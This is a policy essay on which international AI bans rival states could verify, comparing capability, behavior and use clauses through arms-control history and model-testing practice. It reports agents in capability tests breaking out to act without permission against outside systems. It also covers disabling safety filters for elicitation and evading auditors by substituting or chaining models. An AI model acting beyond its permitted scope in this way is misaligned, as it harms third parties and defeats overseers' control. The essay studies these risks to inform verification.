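# Which bans on AI could rival states check? Capability, behavior and use prohibitions compared

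## Three kinds of AI prohibition and the evidence each requires

An AI red line is an international prohibition, without exceptions, on something an AI system can do, something it does, or something people do with it. In September 2025, at the United Nations General Assembly, a campaign called the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on such prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its supporters, including former heads of state and 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, asked for lines that are "clear and verifiable".

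Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own advanced AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. The value of a rival's promise therefore depends largely on evidence that the rival is keeping it, and the evidence needed depends on how negotiators word the ban. Inspectors may have to look in entirely different places under two treaties meant to prevent the same disaster.

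### Models, agents and the states that check them

A modern AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or working code. Developers set the weights by training the model. They run it on enormous quantities of data using specialized chips, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Anyone who obtains the file can copy it. Inspecting the weights reveals little about what the model can do, so people find out by giving it tasks.

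Deployment means putting a trained model into operation, whether for the public or for a few users inside one organization. Many deployed models now work as agents. Software connects them to tools such as a web browser or a command line, and they carry out long chains of actions with little human direction. An agent can break into a computer, which a model stored as a file of weights cannot do until somebody runs it.

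In diplomacy, the verifier is the state that checks compliance and the prover is the state that must show it. In most agreements each party is both. The standard definition of verification, given in *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003) by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), is gathering and analyzing information to judge whether parties are complying. Some of that information comes from the prover's own declarations and from inspections, and some from "national technical means", which are the satellites, signals interception and other tools a state uses to watch a rival without its consent. UNIDIR adds that the term is also a euphemism for everything a state's intelligence services can collect, although treaties that mention national technical means usually permit them only "in accordance with international law", wording meant to exclude espionage.

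*Witness for the Prosecution*, Edward Ifft's essay for the Arms Control Association, distinguishes monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring is the collection of data. Verification, in his stricter sense, is the judgment that a party is or isn't complying, which governments make at the political level. Enforcement is what they do next. For example, when an engineer at a power company records a strange login on a control computer, she is monitoring. If her government concludes that a foreign state has broken an agreement, that is verification, and any sanctions it then imposes are enforcement. Inspectors do the monitoring. Ifft notes that inspection teams may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly to avoid confrontation during fieldwork and partly because a sound judgment may need information that no team can see from one site on one day.

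Collecting the data doesn't guarantee success in the later jobs. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, reviewed disputes under three nuclear and missile treaties and found that resolving them often depended on political rather than technical considerations. Good evidence still matters, because without it states have nothing to settle politically.

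### One hazard in three clauses

Suppose two rival states both fear that an AI system could shut down a national electricity grid. Their negotiators could write that fear into a treaty in any of these forms:

- Capability clause: no state may hold a model able to carry out an attack on an electricity grid.
- Behavior clause: no AI system may enter the computers of an electricity grid without authorization.
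- Use clause: no state may use AI to attack an electricity grid.

A capability prohibition bans developing or holding a system that can do a given thing, such as take down a power grid, whether or not the system ever does it. Whether a model breaches the ban therefore depends on what would happen if somebody ran it with the right tools. To find out, a tester has to run the model against a realistic copy of a grid and make a serious effort to bring out the most it can do, which is known as elicitation. A satellite can photograph the building where the model sits but can't show whether the model could take down a grid, because that evidence is in the model's weights, which the state being checked holds.

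The prover might also hold other weights that it has not declared. Baker and colleagues therefore divide the verifier's work in two: checking that the large-scale computing a state declares is compliant, and checking that the state has no undeclared computing of that size. The second check, for completeness, is needed because even a perfect test of every declared model gives no information about an undeclared one. Regulating what goes into the model instead does not help much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a rule that countries filter especially dangerous knowledge out of training data as moderately easy to follow but harder to verify. One suggested check, re-running part of the chips' work, again requires the prover's cooperation inside its own data centers.

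A behavior prohibition bans a system from doing a given thing in operation. An AI system would breach the behavior clause by entering a grid computer even once without the owner's permission, whether or not a blackout followed. The grid operator holds records of the intrusion, and if the grid is the verifier's own, the verifier can collect them without its rival's help. But those records may not show whether an AI agent or a human hacker with ordinary tools broke in, or who was running the agent. Whoever ran the system holds the logs that could settle this, and that may be a company or ministry in the rival state. The verifier starts with some of the evidence, which is more than it has under the capability clause, but only after an intrusion has happened and somebody has noticed it.

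A use prohibition bans people or states from using AI for a given purpose. To show a breach, a verifier must connect the damage to an AI tool, the tool to a person, and the person to a state. Most of those connections depend on facts about the user, such as orders, payments, messages and a place in a chain of command. Records of these facts are among the most secret documents that the attacking state's military or intelligence services hold. Ifft ranks judging intentions as a difficulty beyond collecting and interpreting data. Use bans that require human control have a related problem. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that participants in a closed meeting of 76 experts in December 2025 warned that outsiders will always struggle to tell whether a human supervisor really weighs a machine's proposal or merely rubber-stamps it.

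| Clause | Fact that breaches it | Where a verifier could observe it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: no state may hold a model able to attack a grid | A model with that ability exists in the state's possession | In the model, by testing it; in data centers, for signs of undeclared models | The prover, almost entirely |
| Behavior: no AI system may enter grid computers without authorization | An AI system entered a grid computer without the owner's permission | In the running system and on the computers it entered | The grid operator for the intrusion; whoever ran the system for its logs |
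| Use: no state may use AI to attack a grid | A state directed AI against a grid | In the conduct of the user: orders, communications, personnel | The attacking state's services; the victim holds the damage |

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) match bans to evidence in a similar way in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a study of domestic law. They sort prohibitions into capability, use and outcome, and observe that bans on capability imply testing in advance, bans on use imply enforcement against conduct, and bans on outcomes imply incident reports and liability. An outcome prohibition targets a harmful result regardless of design or intent. It is similar to a behavior prohibition, but an agent that enters a power grid's control computer, looks around and leaves has breached the behavior clause without breaching a ban on AI-caused blackouts.

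In the rules that Schwab and colleagues mapped, prohibitions cover what an actor does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. This is because legislatures mostly regulate the conduct of people and companies. A government can enforce such rules at home through its courts and police, but a verifier has neither inside its rival's borders. The mapping also leaves out defense and national security, the fields in which a state would prepare an attack on a grid. The popularity of use bans in domestic law is therefore weak evidence that they would work between rivals.

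### Hard cases

If the owner of a model that could black out a country stores the weights on a locked-away disk and never runs the model, the owner fully breaches the capability clause but not the behavior or use clauses. The verifier has no victim to interview and no attack logs to read, only the weights and whatever traces the training left. If the owner never tested the model for this capability, even the owner may not know about the breach. Negotiators could fix this by forbidding states to "knowingly" hold such a model, but then the verifier would have to prove what officials knew, which is the worst evidentiary problem with the use clause.

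The word "able" also needs defining. It could mean able alone or with a team of engineers, and against a well-defended grid or a neglected one. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site by supporters of the campaign, suggests fixing one point that is definitely acceptable and another that is definitely unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area between them through case studies. That is sensible drafting advice, but between rivals, a prover would want its best model to fall in that grey area.

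Suppose a developer builds a replica of a power grid's control network and tests an agent on it, and the agent breaks in. This does not breach the behavior clause, because the developer owns the replica and permitted the attempt. But the test log is strong evidence of a breach of the capability clause, which prohibits states from having models capable of such a break-in.

If the agent leaves the replica and enters somebody's real computers, that is a breach, even if everyone involved thought they were running a test. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two leading developers all reported in July 2026 that agents undergoing capability tests had acted without permission against people and systems outside the test. The institute alone counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. A treaty therefore has to judge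 a breach by who owns the computer the agent entered, regardless of what the experimenters called the exercise. Drafters also have to allow for the fact that the tests a capability clause requires can themselves cause breaches of a behavior clause, and that states which test and report carefully will record the most breaches.

In the third case, a general orders an agent to cut the power in a rival's capital, and it does. This plainly breaches the use clause. Whether it also breaches the behavior clause depends on whose authorization counts. If the general's own chain of command could authorize the attack, the clause would permit every attack that a state orders. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by a group that included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, closes this gap by defining unacceptable behaviors as actions that a system must not take even at a human's request.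 Its list includes a ban on breaking into computer systems. Under that definition, with authorization meaning the grid owner's permission, the attack breaches both clauses.

This overlap helps the verifier, who can establish that an AI system broke into the grid even without finding the order. Which clauses are breached also depends on who is involved. A criminal gang that sends an agent into the grid breaches the behavior clause but not the use clause, which covers only states. A state that attacks the grid with human hackers and no AI breaches neither clause. A power company that hires specialists to probe its own defenses with an AI agent complies with both, but the model on the specialists' computers may well put the country in breach of the capability clause. One reason a state might hesitate to sign a capability ban is that it covers defensive tools as well as offensive ones.

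### What systems "can do"

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* uses two categories rather than three. Its FAQ says that red lines could focus on AI uses, meaning how humans and organizations may use the systems, or on AI behaviors, defined as "what the AI systems can do". In a treaty, that definition would put capability and behavior under one heading, and two of the FAQ's behavior lines do refer to capabilities. One would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without explicit human authorization. Another would prohibit the uncontrolled release of "cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". To check the second line, an inspector would need laboratory tests of what the agent can do, a deployment record showing whether somebody released it, and an audit of how good the controls on it were.

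The FAQ also presents AI companies' safety policies as limits on AI behavior that are already in operation, and quotes OpenAI's commitment to halt development of models above a critical level of capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. But a test result triggers that commitment, whether or not a model has misbehaved.

Other sources also mix capability and behavior. Fast Company (2025) described the campaign's second category as "unacceptable behaviours, capabilities or actions". The post on the OECD's site would require systems to be unable, by design, to perform the forbidden act. Combining the two is reasonable when a regulator has authority over the developer, because a system that cannot do something will not do it, and the regulator can require proof of both before a product goes on sale. The post puts that burden on the developer, but concedes that many developers of today's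 language models probably could not meet it. A verifier checking a rival state cannot demand such proof by withholding product approval.

An inspector checking a rival state's compliance with a ban on grid-attacking "behavior" could ask for too little or too much because of the merged wording. If she takes the word to mean acts, she asks for logs and incident reports, finds no intrusion, and leaves without learning about the model on the locked disk. If she takes it to mean ability, she asks for the weights and a laboratory, and her hosts reply that none of their systems has entered any grid and that the treaty gives her no right to more. Baker and colleagues observe that verifiers can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. But a refusal is much weaker evidence when the treaty leaves it unclear whether she was entitled to what she asked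 for.

She could also get the weights, find that the model is able to attack a grid, and then see her own government announce that the rival has been attacking grids. Ifft warns against confusing the ability to do something with having done it. He writes that saying a country has the "capability" to make biological weapons sounds like an accusation, but it is true of any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry.

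The campaign's organizers have not committed to the two-part scheme. The FAQ leaves exact definitions to scientists and diplomats, and a later report by The Future Society, which helps manage the campaign, refers separately to use cases, behaviors and capabilities. The examples are still hard to sort. The FAQ lists a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority to AI among the use prohibitions, but the experts at the December meeting discussed a ban on any AI system "having the capability" to trigger a launch. An inspector would check the first ban by studying command procedures, and the second by examining the software and what it connects to.

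The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty considered forbidding preparations for a nuclear explosion but ultimately forbade only the explosion itself. As Ifft explains, even clear evidence of apparent preparations is not a legitimate ground for requesting an on-site inspection under that treaty. The equivalent decision for AI is whether a model that could attack a power grid, but has not, is grounds for an inspection. A ban on "behaviors" that means "what the AI systems can do" leaves inspectors and the inspected state to argue over that question when the inspectors arrive.

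## What counts as adequate verification between rivals

No verification scheme catches every violation, so a government thinking of signing a ban has to decide how much doubt it can live with. Five properties of a scheme bear on that decision:

- Probability of detection: the chance that the verifier notices a violation if one happens.
- False alarms: how often the scheme signals a violation when there is none.
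- Completeness: whether the checks reach models, chips and sites that the prover left out of its declaration.
- Secrets exposed: what the verifier learns beyond whether the prover is complying.
- Time: how soon the verifier finds out, compared with how soon the violation pays off.

### What an alarm is worth

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival violates the capability clause from the grid example in 5% of years. The monitoring scheme raises an alarm in 80% of years with a violation and 10% of years without one.

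Over 1,000 such years there would be 50 violations, and the scheme would catch 40 of them. The 950 clean years would produce 95 false alarms. Of the 135 alarms, 40 would be right, or about 30%. A government that imposed sanctions after every alarm would punish an innocent rival about seven times out of ten.

The alarm is still useful, because it raises the probability of a violation from 5% to 30%, and a year without an alarm lowers it to about 1%. Reducing false alarms would do much more than better detection to make alarms believable. If the scheme caught every violation with the same false alarm rate, an alarm would be right 34% of the time. If it still caught 80% of violations but gave false alarms in only 1% of years without a violation, an alarm would be right 81% of the time.

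A second check can also help. If inspectors with the same error rates followed up the alarm and also found signs of a violation, the probability would rise to about 77%. That figure assumes the errors in the two checks are independent. If a legitimate program to defend the grid looks like an attack program to both the monitors and the inspectors, the second check adds little evidence.

Nobody knows the true rate of violations, which depends partly on the verification scheme because a state that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. An 80% detection rate may apply only to sites the prover declared. If half of all violations happen at undeclared sites, where the verifier has a 10% chance of detecting them, the overall detection rate falls to 45%.

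### Why states refuse inspections that would clear them

More access for inspectors would improve most of these numbers. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states so often refuse to grant it. Their argument has five steps:

1. Arming is expensive. Two rivals would both be better off if they negotiated the settlement that their arms race would produce and kept the money.
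2. A state will keep such a deal only if its rival would probably catch it cheating. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.
3. Satellites and spies sometimes meet that requirement. Where they don't, the state under suspicion can let inspectors in, and with enough access detection would be certain. Fear of secret cheating therefore can't explain by itself why deals are rare.
4. Inspectors also learn other things, such as how to attack the base they are visiting. If they learn enough, their government will do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. The security requirement is that openness must stay below that point.
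5. A deal therefore needs a level of openness that is high enough for the verifier and low enough for the prover. If no such level exists, both states arm, although both would have preferred a deal.

The conflict between the two requirements is the transparency-security tradeoff. Coe and Vaynman express the transparency requirement as an inequality. In simpler notation, and ignoring the lower value of future gains, a state has no reason to cheat secretly if:

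(p + d(1 − p)) × S ≥ p × G − c

Here p is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and d is the chance that monitoring catches a round that has not succeeded. S is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance, c is the cost of arming, and G is the value of being newly armed, compared with being caught and punished. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose. The cheat loses it even when arming succeeds, because the new weapons then become known. The right side is the expected gain from trying.

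Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and c is 1. Monitoring then has to catch at least 22% of unsuccessful rounds of arming if each round has a 10% chance of success, and about 63% if the chance is 20%. States therefore have to watch a technology much more closely when a rival can develop it quickly. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons of similar impact, because warships are large and look different from civilian ships.

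The inequality leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that these make a deal harder to sustain, because a state may be punished even though it complied.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. They attribute this to fear for the regime's survival, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz. The office that had hidden the weapons programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials wrongly took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

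The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles, shows how the tradeoff between verification and secrecy can become less severe. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but then concluded that it could not accept them at its own plants. It later proposed access to a single production facility, where a sensor would detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Both governments came to see the risk to their secrets as small and agreed to the treaty.

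These cases show that governments feared exposure and acted on it. They are weaker evidence that the governments would have reached a deal without that fear, since the rivals in each case had other reasons to distrust each other. Coe and Vaynman also assume that both sides would gain from a deal, which may not be true of a state that expects to win a race outright.

### Whether the forbidden thing looks like the permitted thing

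In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two variables to try to predict for which technologies the tradeoff will be severe. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors will see.

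Battleships are easy to tell from cargo ships, so states limited them in the 1920s without inspecting shipyards that held other secrets. Uranium enrichment for a power station looks much like enrichment for a bomb, but nuclear technology has few uses and is usually kept separate from other activities, so states could tolerate intrusive inspections. Ballistic missiles in silos were both recognizable and specialized. The worst combination is a technology that is hard to distinguish and used everywhere, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". Five of the 24 technologies they examined, including drones and cyber weapons, were in the dead zone for at least part of their history. The only agreement they found in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which had major verification problems.

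A technology can move between categories. In the early 1960s Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch facilities, but a decade later the missiles were in silos and American analysts could tell the two apart. Satellites became harder to distinguish from weapons, because spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". This is an extrapolation from their data, which cover weapons and the platforms that carry them. They excluded technologies that merely improve other weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. They also assess AI as a whole, whereas a treaty would contain particular clauses. The three kinds of ban in the grid example come out differently:

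| Ban | Can an observer tell forbidden from permitted? | What else would the necessary access reveal? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Rarely. A model that finds weaknesses for a grid's defenders can find them for an attacker. | A great deal. The same model and data centers may serve companies, the armed forces and intelligence services. |
| Behavior | Often, for the owner of the computers, who knows whether it gave permission. Telling an AI agent from a human intruder is harder. | Little, if the victim's own records are enough. A great deal, if the verifier needs the logs of whoever ran the agent. |
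| Use | Rarely before an attack, because planning one can look like research. Afterward the hostile purpose may be plain, but not who gave the order or whether AI was involved. | A great deal, including orders, personnel and methods of operation. |

The capability ban is clearly in the dead zone, and so is the use ban, at least until an attack happens. The behavior ban is partly outside it because the victim holds some of the evidence. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states may do better to manage behaviors than to limit capabilities, though by behaviors they mean conduct in general, including how states use AI. They accept that states would then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. A ban on unauthorized entry reduces this problem somewhat, since an intruder may be inside a grid's computers for some time before cutting the power.

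### Seven inspections or three

A government that knew its error rates would still have to decide whether they were acceptable. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on that in 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but couldn't always tell them from earthquakes, so Washington wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors.

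Early that year the United States was asking for seven inspections annually, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, Daley (2026) argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

The history of how many inspections the United States demanded supports him. TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* records that the United States suggested 20 inspections in 1960. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) described eight to ten as a substantial cut from the earlier demand for 12 to 20. The demand fell to seven in February 1963. In April, Britain and the United States were believed to have offered 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according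 to a newspaper report, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that members of Kennedy's administration disagreed about how many were necessary.

Science did affect the argument. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, written during the deadlock, observed that advances in seismology had made the American insistence on inspections appear unwarranted. But instruments could only show how many tremors would remain unexplained, and a president still had to judge how many of those to tolerate.

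Khrushchev objected that more than three visits a year would amount to spying. Kennedy acknowledged that a suspicious tremor might occur at a sensitive defense installation, and he offered to accept any reasonable precaution against espionage on the way to a site. He also mentioned Congress, which would have to accept whatever standard he negotiated.

A compromise at five inspections might not have saved the full test ban. When the final talks opened in July, Khrushchev refused any inspections, according to the U.S. State Department's summary. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. They left out underground tests, which would have required inspectors. The U.S. Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19, while the government was already preparing a series of larger underground explosions.

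Domestic opponents of a ban can use real uncertainty to keep the standard for verification too high to meet. Daley takes the example of muffled nuclear tests from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on geology, construction and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a test ban assumed the conditions most favorable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as disqualifying. Supporters pointed to the difficulty of the operation and the consequences of being caught.

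Scholars disagree about how much weight to give these domestic fights. Some earlier work treated them as the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a deal only because the tradeoff rules out the monitoring that would satisfy them. The test-ban record fits both accounts, since Khrushchev feared spies and Kennedy had to persuade the Senate. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can also make agreement possible. She argues that rivals that already had informal understandings tend to hedge with a lightly monitored treaty, while those that expected deception take a risk on an intensively verified one.

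Negotiators of an AI ban would have to agree on how much verification is enough. For the capability clause, they would have to decide how damaging a model must be before missing it matters, how likely the verifier must be to find it, and how many months the search may take. A state that fears a blackout in one small town and a state that fears losing its whole grid could disagree about whether the same scheme is adequate.

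### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Better sensors and analysis can either help or hinder verification. Coe and Vaynman conjecture that arms control became more common in the later twentieth century partly because satellites and electronic interception let states check more without inspections. But Vaynman warned in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that monitoring which also makes espionage more effective increases the security risk of transparency. She judges a new technology by how it affects what a state can observe without a rival's consent, whether the parties can demonstrate control over the information collected, and how easily a state can hide cheating.

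Daley applies this warning to AI. His test case is a U.S.-Chinese agreement to declare every training run above a set amount of computation and let the other side monitor it. Computation is easier to monitor than most aspects of AI because data centers are visible industrial sites. But information about a data center's chips, network traffic and workloads could also show the other side how quickly the country can mobilize computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

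AI makes the problem worse because the verifier can use the tools that find a forbidden training run to draw other conclusions from harmless-looking compliance data. A series of simple reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments and, when combined with satellite images, electricity use and hiring records, when the next model is due. The verifier can also store the data and analyze them years later with better systems, so the prover has to guard against inferences that nobody can yet make.

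Daley describes a feedback loop. The prover fears what the verifier could infer from the information it hands over, so it restricts that information. The verifier is then less sure of compliance, and its domestic skeptics demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the prover's fear. Better monitoring can therefore reduce the range of terms both states would accept.

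Under Coe and Vaynman's two requirements, better analysis can either widen or shrink the room for a deal. The verifier learns more about compliance from each piece of data, so it needs less openness to be confident. It can also extract more secrets from the same data, so the prover can safely offer less. The room for a deal shrinks if the second effect is larger. Satellites mostly had the first effect, because they watched missile silos without the owner's cooperation. Reports from inside a data center are more exposed to the second. Daley offers no case in which better monitoring destroyed an agreement that was otherwise within reach, and the seismology of the early 1960s weakened the case for intrusive inspections. His loop is plausible, but there is no evidence yet of how strong it would be.

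His main remedy is to separate evidence of compliance from secret information, a property he calls "filterability". The equipment and procedures should let the verifier learn whether a training run stayed within the limit without learning how the laboratory ran it, because a promise from inspectors to ignore what they happen to see would not be enough. The prover should be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would test the system for leaks, including those that appear only when somebody asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. The missile sensor devised for the INF talks did something similar for one physical object.

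Daley calls it conjecture whether monitoring advanced computing can achieve this against a hostile state. He cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, far less than a whole treaty would require. A filter also wouldn't control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

Daley also proposes that the parties agree in advance on which forms of cheating to test for, and have independent teams repeat the tests and report their uncertainty. Opponents would then find it harder to present every imaginable evasion as proof that the whole agreement is worthless. He expects both measures to slow the loop but not stop it. He adds that a scheme that detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

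### What five years of work might change

Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about AI because they assume that inspectors would have to see inside AI systems. Much of the technical research on verification tries to make that unnecessary. In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues rated several kinds of agreement twice in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. One rating assumed that states implemented the agreement immediately, and the other assumed that they first made five years of serious effort.

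| Agreement | If implemented in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

For data centers, the answer changes from "no" to "yes" only with new equipment. One scheme would place special-purpose verification hardware in the prover's data centers and run sensitive checks in a neutral data center that both sides had built and inspected. Neither side would see the other's data. In theory this would remove the tradeoff, although Harack and colleagues concede that no real system would be perfect. Verification improves much less for weapons because they are mobile and secret. A state can't easily attach monitoring equipment to a drone in combat, and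 it would not want its rival to know how the drone makes decisions.

The ratings are expert judgments, not results of trials. To make them more robust, Harack and colleagues adopted four pessimistic assumptions:

1. Developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency, so verification has to cover small sites as well as large ones.
2. Algorithms may improve quickly, so a given amount of computing power may produce much more capable models.
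3. Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
4. Future treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

The first assumption makes completeness harder to achieve, and the last two mean that verification would expose more secrets. Harack and colleagues are less pessimistic about governments. Their forecast depends on states having the political will to develop the equipment and install it across their important infrastructure. Without that will, they write, AI computations "will remain largely unverifiable". The five years begin when serious work does, so the time since July 2025 does not by itself bring what the second column describes any closer.

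Satellites and spies could not replace this cooperation. Harack and colleagues expect them to show the broad outline of a rival's computing and power infrastructure, which would make undeclared sites riskier to run. But these methods would not reliably show what the computers inside were doing. Limits on ordinary cyber weapons are even harder to verify because states can develop and stockpile the weapons in secret, and Harack and colleagues consider robust agreements about their creation infeasible.

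Adequate verification at data centers would also not be enough to verify the capability clause. The equipment could show that the prover ran an agreed test on a declared model and reported the true score. Whether a low score means the model can't attack a grid depends on how good the test is.

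## Capability prohibitions: testing a rival's model

To check a ban on models able to attack an electricity grid, a verifier needs a test that distinguishes models with that ability from those without it. Companies and government institutes already test models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, but with the developer's help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* noted in 2024 that outside tests relied almost entirely on trust that the developer was not trying to deceive the testers. A state testing its rival's model can't rely on such trust.

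### How a dangerous-capability test works

A test for the grid clause would have five parts:

1. Tasks. The testers write problems that stand for the feared ability, such as finding a flaw in a controller's software or cutting the power on a replica grid.
2. Access. The developer gives the testers some way to reach the model. With black-box access they send it prompts and read its outputs, as a customer does. Grey-box access adds a partial view of its internal workings and lets them train it further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. White-box access opens all of its internal computations.
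3. Elicitation. To bring out the model's best performance, the testers might reword the instructions, switch off safety filters, supply tools, allow more time or fine-tune the model on similar problems.
4. Score. They run each task many times and count the successes.
5. Threshold. They compare the score with a limit fixed in advance, such as one successful blackout in 20 attempts.

The three levels of access come from *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which warns that filters on a finished product can hide a model's full capabilities. It adds that query caps may leave testers with too few runs for reliable statistics. Suppose each of an agent's attempts to cause a blackout has an independent 1% chance of success. Testers limited to 100 attempts would have a 37% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who could make 500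 attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one.

Outside testers today get much less access than a rival would want. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version over the internet, and let METR read the raw chain of thought, the working text that the model produces before an answer. METR does not list the model's weights among what it received. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR says their review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information.

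*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for such work. At the lowest, which is much like METR's evaluation, auditors test over the internet for a few weeks with limited inside information. At the highest, called "treaty-grade", auditors who fully understand the company's systems, hardware and governance run continuous checks designed to catch active deception.

### The right model and the only model

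A low score on a capability test is good evidence of compliance only if the rival uses the tested model and has no stronger one, and the test drew out what the model can do.

Commercial customers already have trouble checking which model they are using. When they pay for a named model over the internet, they can't see which weights produce the answers, and the provider could save money by substituting a smaller or compressed model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites earlier research that found a third of the audited services offering Llama, a family of published models, deviated from the reference weights.

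Auditors can compare outputs statistically to detect a substituted model, but outputs also vary for harmless reasons. *CertClaim* (2026) reports that existing methods either wrongly flag honest providers that have made authorized changes or miss models derived from the claimed one. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) finds that checks based only on output or style are often weak against realistic substitution. A state hiding a weapon would presumably try harder to deceive auditors than a company cutting costs.

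Derived models matter for a ban because fine-tuning takes relatively little computing power, so a prover could submit a harmless version for testing and then train the banned capability into it. Honest developers also change their models between outside testing and release. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests a tamper-resistant record of changes, which could show that the model in service differs only slightly from the tested one. Such a record would help, but even a small change to the weights could substantially change what the model can do.

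The prover could also connect several models that each pass the test individually. Harack and colleagues consider this a particularly hard problem, because an automatic test of one model may not show how the prover will combine it with others. They suggest requiring strict declarations of how data and control move between systems. The prover would then have to show that none of its declared models directs other powerful ones.

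Testing a declared model cannot reveal undeclared ones, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using intelligence to look for them. A verifier could watch for economic or military results that the declared models could not produce, recruit insiders, or receive reports from whistleblowers. But according to the report, AI development and cyber operations are likely to be difficult to detect this way, and a grid-attack model is built for cyber operations. The report also mentions stealing a rival's models and testing them at home. This would give the verifier access, but the rival could reasonably treat the theft as hostile. Limiting the computing power available for training would also restrict what kinds of undeclared models a rival could build.

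### One model, several scores

Users often keep finding new abilities in a model for months after its release. Harack and colleagues therefore treat any test result as a lower bound on what the model can do. How far the model's real ability exceeds that bound depends partly on the test equipment.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a player must work out the rules and goal without instructions. In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model under two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, passes it each task and controls what it can remember. The results provide an unusually clear comparison, although ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test dangerous abilities.

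GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% under ARC Prize's Standard harness, which preserves only the notes the model selects. Its score fell as low as 17.5% when the testers changed how much reasoning it did. Under the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, it scored above 96% at every setting and up to 99.9%. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run, so a verifier could not be sure of finding the higher score by spending more.

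ARC Prize publishes both figures because the Standard harness tests every company's models in the same way, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The higher score is the relevant one for a capability ban, because a state planning an attack would use the best software it had.

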